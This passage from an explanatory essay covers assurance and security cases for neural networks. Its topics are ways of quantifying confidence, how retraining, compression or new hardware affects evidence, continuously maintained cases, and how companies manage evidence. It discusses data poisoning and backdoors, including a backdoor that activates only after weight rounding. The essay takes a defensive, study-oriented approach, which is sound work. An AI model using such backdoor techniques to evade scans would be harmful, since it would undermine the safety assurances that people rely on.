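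Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" and make them more proportionate. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) report in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that industry authorities, including the British Ministry of Defence, reviewed the idea and rejected it. Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher whom SCSC quotes, wants certification to focus on trying to show that a system is unsafe. SCSC responds that this could replace one bias with another. It prefers a case that argues both sides, or two separate cases, as a court hears the prosecution and the defence.

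SCSC adds that a case can be successful without establishing its top claim, because it is useful to know that a system isn't yet safe enough. By this standard, a security case that leaves the claims about poisoned data open is still successful.

The main reply to the critics is that reviewers can at least challenge an explicit argument. Rushby acknowledges that the theory of assurance cases has weaknesses, but argues that conventional standards have similar ones, which are harder to see because the standards leave out the reasoning behind them. When the reasoning is written down, a reviewer can ask why the developers' work would stop an attacker.

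This advantage depends on having reviewers. Committees examine a standard intensively before they publish it, but Rushby points out that perhaps only the developers and a regulator will ever examine a case written for one product. He therefore recommends adapting templates that many specialists have already scrutinised.

### Adding up the doubts

Reviewers sometimes want to express their confidence as a number. Suppose that a top claim follows from twenty smaller claims, and that the reviewers have a 1% doubt about each. Rushby uses a rule from the philosopher Ernest Adams, according to which the doubt about a conclusion is at most the sum of the doubts about its premises:

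*d*(top) ≤ *d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*₂₀ = 20 × 1% = 20%

If each of the twenty smaller claims has a 1% chance of being false, they add at most 20% doubt to the top claim, whether or not they are independent. Imagine 100 equally likely possibilities, with each smaller claim false in exactly one of them. If all twenty are false in the same one, only that possibility threatens the top claim, so the doubt is 1%. If each is false in a different one, the doubt is 20%, which is the maximum because twenty claims that each fail once can't affect more than twenty possibilities. If the claims were independent, the doubt would be 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18.2%.

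The rule requires the smaller claims to be enough to establish the top claim. If the author may have left something out, the completeness claim needs its own figure, which is added to the sum.

With many claims, the bound becomes useless. For 100 claims with 1% doubt each, it allows 100% doubt in the top claim, though confidence would still be 37% if the claims were independent. A single weak claim can also sharply lower the guaranteed confidence. Rushby calculates that ten claims, each held with 99% confidence, guarantee at least 90% for the top claim, but if confidence in just one of them falls to 50%, the guarantee falls to 41%. If reviewers are only 50% sure that a supplier hasn't planted a backdoor, and the argument needs that claim, evidence about secure boot can't raise the confidence the argument provides above 50%.

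### Can anyone put a number on an attacker?

The 1% figures in the sum need some basis. Rushby interprets them as subjective probabilities, which measure how strongly somebody believes a claim and don't require a record of past events. On this view, a reviewer can reasonably have a 1% doubt about a labeller's honesty. The York researchers' objection to putting probabilities on attackers also applies to this figure.

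One reason for scepticism is that attackers can respond to the case. If they learn that the company checks every label twice but hardly supervises the person who settles disputes over labels, they will approach that person, and the reviewers' estimate for that route of attack will be out of date.

Another is that attackers choose when and how the system fails. Rushby gives a formula for the chance that software survives *n* independent uses without a failure:

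*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ

Here *p* is the probability that the software has no faults, and *q* is the chance that faulty software fails on a randomly selected use. For an aircraft, many flights without a failure are evidence that *q* is small. But if a network has a backdoor, *q* may be almost zero until somebody presents the trigger, and close to 1 afterwards. Even a million journeys without a failure are therefore very little evidence of how the network will behave during an attack.

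Reviewers can partly avoid the problem by using conditional figures, such as the number of labels that could be false if one labeller in 100 is dishonest. Others can then check the arithmetic, and the assumption about the attacker is stated in the context. Even Rushby, who is optimistic about probabilistic methods, values them less for their exact results than for showing how much each kind of evidence matters.

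Goodenough and colleagues proposed counting defeaters instead. If reviewers have resolved eight out of ten, they write the result as 8|10, which is called a Baconian probability after Francis Bacon. Rushby objects that this isn't a probability in the mathematical sense and is easy to inflate. An author can add ten trivial defeaters, resolve them all, and turn 8|10 into 18|20 without making the product any more secure.

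### Research on confidence in 2026

Several recent methods use subjective logic, which separates evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence. A reviewer divides a total of 1 among belief, disbelief and uncertainty. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, calculate these from test results. With *r* successes and *s* failures, the three values are

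belief = *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief = *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2), uncertainty = 2/(*r* + *s* + 2)

Their example is a network that detects traffic cones. It found 2,334 cones in tests and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.9558, a disbelief of 0.0434 and an uncertainty of 0.0008. The uncertainty is so small only because there were many tests. All three figures would be the same if the network had a backdoor triggered by a sticker that appeared on none of the 2,440 cones. The researchers add uncertainty to allow for doubts about the dataset's quality, but how much to add is a matter of judgement.

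*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of calculation to a whole argument, including the inferences. In a small example with three pieces of evidence, each inference has a belief of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.05. Even with complete belief in all the evidence, belief in the top claim is only 0.86, because the uncertainty about the inferences accumulates. With more realistic beliefs of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 in the evidence, the top claim has a belief of 0.74, a disbelief of 0.05 and an uncertainty of 0.21.

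Unlike Adams's bound, some of these calculations assume that the pieces of evidence are independent. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that this is often false, for example when several measurements use the same dataset. This is a serious limitation for poisoning because one corrupted dataset can affect the network, its backup and the tests of both.

Practitioners seldom use quantitative methods to assess confidence in assurance cases. Herd and colleagues cite a recent study in which the main concern was the extra effort, together with poor guidance. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) presents a model that estimates this effort and how it grows with the size of the argument. It applies the model to two established methods, Bayesian belief networks and Dempster-Shafer theory, and to a third called Certus. Certus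 can require the most decisions in the worst case but takes less effort on average than the other two. The comparison does not assess how accurate the resulting numbers are.

### What a change does to the evidence

A company may retrain its detector every few months, compress it again for a cheaper chip or move it to a new computer. Each change affects the evidence differently:

| Change | Provenance records | Poisoning certificates | Backdoor scans | Signatures |
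|---|---|---|---|---|
| New training data | Still valid for the old data; new items need their own | Survive a few additions with a lower tolerance | Repeat on the new weights | Sign the new file |
| Fine-tuning | Still valid for the starting weights; record the new step | Lost if all the voting models share the new data | Repeat on the new weights | Sign the new file |
| Compression | Still valid if a record links the two files | Count the compressed models' votes | Repeat on the compressed network | Sign the new file |
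| New hardware | Still valid | Count the votes again on the new hardware | Still valid if the weights are the same | Still valid if the file is the same |

New data can make totals based on old provenance records wrong, even though the records themselves remain true. If the case claims that untrusted suppliers provided at most 20 pictures, somebody has to recount after every delivery.

A poisoning certificate can survive a small delivery of new pictures. In Deep Partition Aggregation, where many models vote, each new picture can change only one vote. If the reading of a sign tolerates *r* inserted pictures and the company adds *m* ≤ *r*, the reading stays the same and the new tolerance is at least *r* − *m*. A tolerance of 20 would fall to no less than 15 after five additions. A delivery of 5,000 pictures would exceed that tolerance, and the company would have to retrain nearly all the models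 and calculate new certificates.

Evidence from a backdoor scan is much less durable, because retraining produces different weights. Pallakonda and colleagues found that the same poisoned data can produce a weak backdoor in one training run and a strong one in the next.

After fine-tuning, the records for the original weights are still useful if the company adds the new dataset, program and settings. But if it fine-tunes all the voting models on the same pictures, one poisoned picture could influence every vote, so the proof no longer applies. Engineers can preserve the proof by using the same fixed rule to divide the new pictures among the models. They also need a new scan, which can focus on the changes to the weights.

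Compressing a network by rounding its weights doesn't change who supplied the training data. But an attacker who knows the rounding rule might choose weights whose backdoor works only after rounding, so scanning only the original network isn't enough. For a system of voting models, the proof still holds if engineers compress each model separately by a fixed procedure. If they use the same sample pictures to adjust all the models, one bad picture could affect every vote. The compressed file also needs its own signature.

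Moving an unchanged network file to new hardware leaves its signature valid. If the new chip needs the network compiled differently, the company needs new evidence that the compiled version is an approved one. The move most weakens the evidence about weights in memory, because results from one type of memory may not apply to another. Engineers also have to repeat the tests of secure boot and error correction.

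A new signature on a retrained network can make the whole case look up to date when it isn't. Each test report and scan should include the hash of the file it examined, so that a reviewer can see which ones concern an older network. Some evidence doesn't depend on the weights. For example, a test in which engineers send false detections to the brake controller remains valid after retraining, as long as the controller and the format of the detections stay the same.

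### Cases that are updated continuously

Feakins and colleagues criticise safety cases for advanced AI that concentrate on the decision to release a system. In established safety work, developers begin the case at the start of a project and maintain it until they retire the product. Keeping the case up to date by hand is laborious, but a case that isn't maintained becomes what Tim Kelly, one of the York researchers, called "shelf-ware" in 2008.

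In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao proposes automating part of the maintenance. Each claim becomes a machine-readable record with a measured value, the conditions under which it applies and the hash of the file it concerns. When a file changes, a program finds every claim that depends on it and rechecks only those. The program can block a release if a required claim fails.

Zhao demonstrates a prototype on a chatbot that answers questions from a collection of documents. The collection starts with 8,000 documents and an accuracy of 95%. When 2,000 documents with an accuracy of 80% are added, the program calculates a weighted average of 92% and updates the claim. Later, the chatbot's error rate in use rises from 2% to 5%, exceeding a 3% limit that triggers an alert and a 4% limit that makes the system return to the previous version.

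The example illustrates the procedure but doesn't test it against an attacker. Average accuracy is a poor measure of poisoning, because 20 poisoned documents among 10,000 would lower it by at most 0.2 percentage points. A rule for poisoning should count the items from untrusted suppliers. Zhao's design makes checking each record's digital signature optional, but a security case would need this check to stop an intruder from submitting false records. An automatic return to the previous version would conflict with a car's block on installing old files, so the company would have to sign the old network again as a new release.

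Herd and Heinemann update confidence in a claim while the system is running. They tested their method in a driving simulator, where a program measures the share of nearby cones the detector misses in each frame and records a violation if that share exceeds a limit. Confidence rises gradually during periods without violations and drops immediately when one occurs. The simulator provides the position of every cone, but a real car would need another way to find out what its detector had missed.

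For security, the rule for raising confidence is the weaker part of this method, because a period without violations may mean only that the attacker is waiting. A violation is more informative, since it gives engineers something to investigate whether or not it was deliberate.

### Finding the evidence inside a company

Even a well-designed update procedure fails if nobody knows where the evidence is. For *Managing Security Evidence in Safety-Critical Organizations*, Mohamad, Steghöfer and colleagues (2024) interviewed staff at six European companies, four in the automotive industry and two in medicine, in seven two-hour sessions. The companies often did not recognise documents such as test reports or design reviews as security evidence, and they did not manage such evidence across the organisation. The researchers attribute this partly to gaps in education and partly to a lack of processes.

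In his thesis, Mohamad adds that companies mostly left the work to individual teams, and that the difficulties were mainly organisational rather than technical. Software could make some tasks more efficient, but someone still has to be responsible for the evidence as a whole.

The sample was small and came from the researchers' own contacts. It may also give too favourable a picture, because many other companies replied that security evidence was on their agenda but nobody was working on it yet.

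A neural network makes the organisational problem harder because the evidence is spread among more people. The labelling contractor has the log of who labelled each picture, the machine-learning team has the training records, and the hardware team has the memory tests. If the machine-learning team retrains the network without telling anyone, the security team may keep citing a scan of the old weights.
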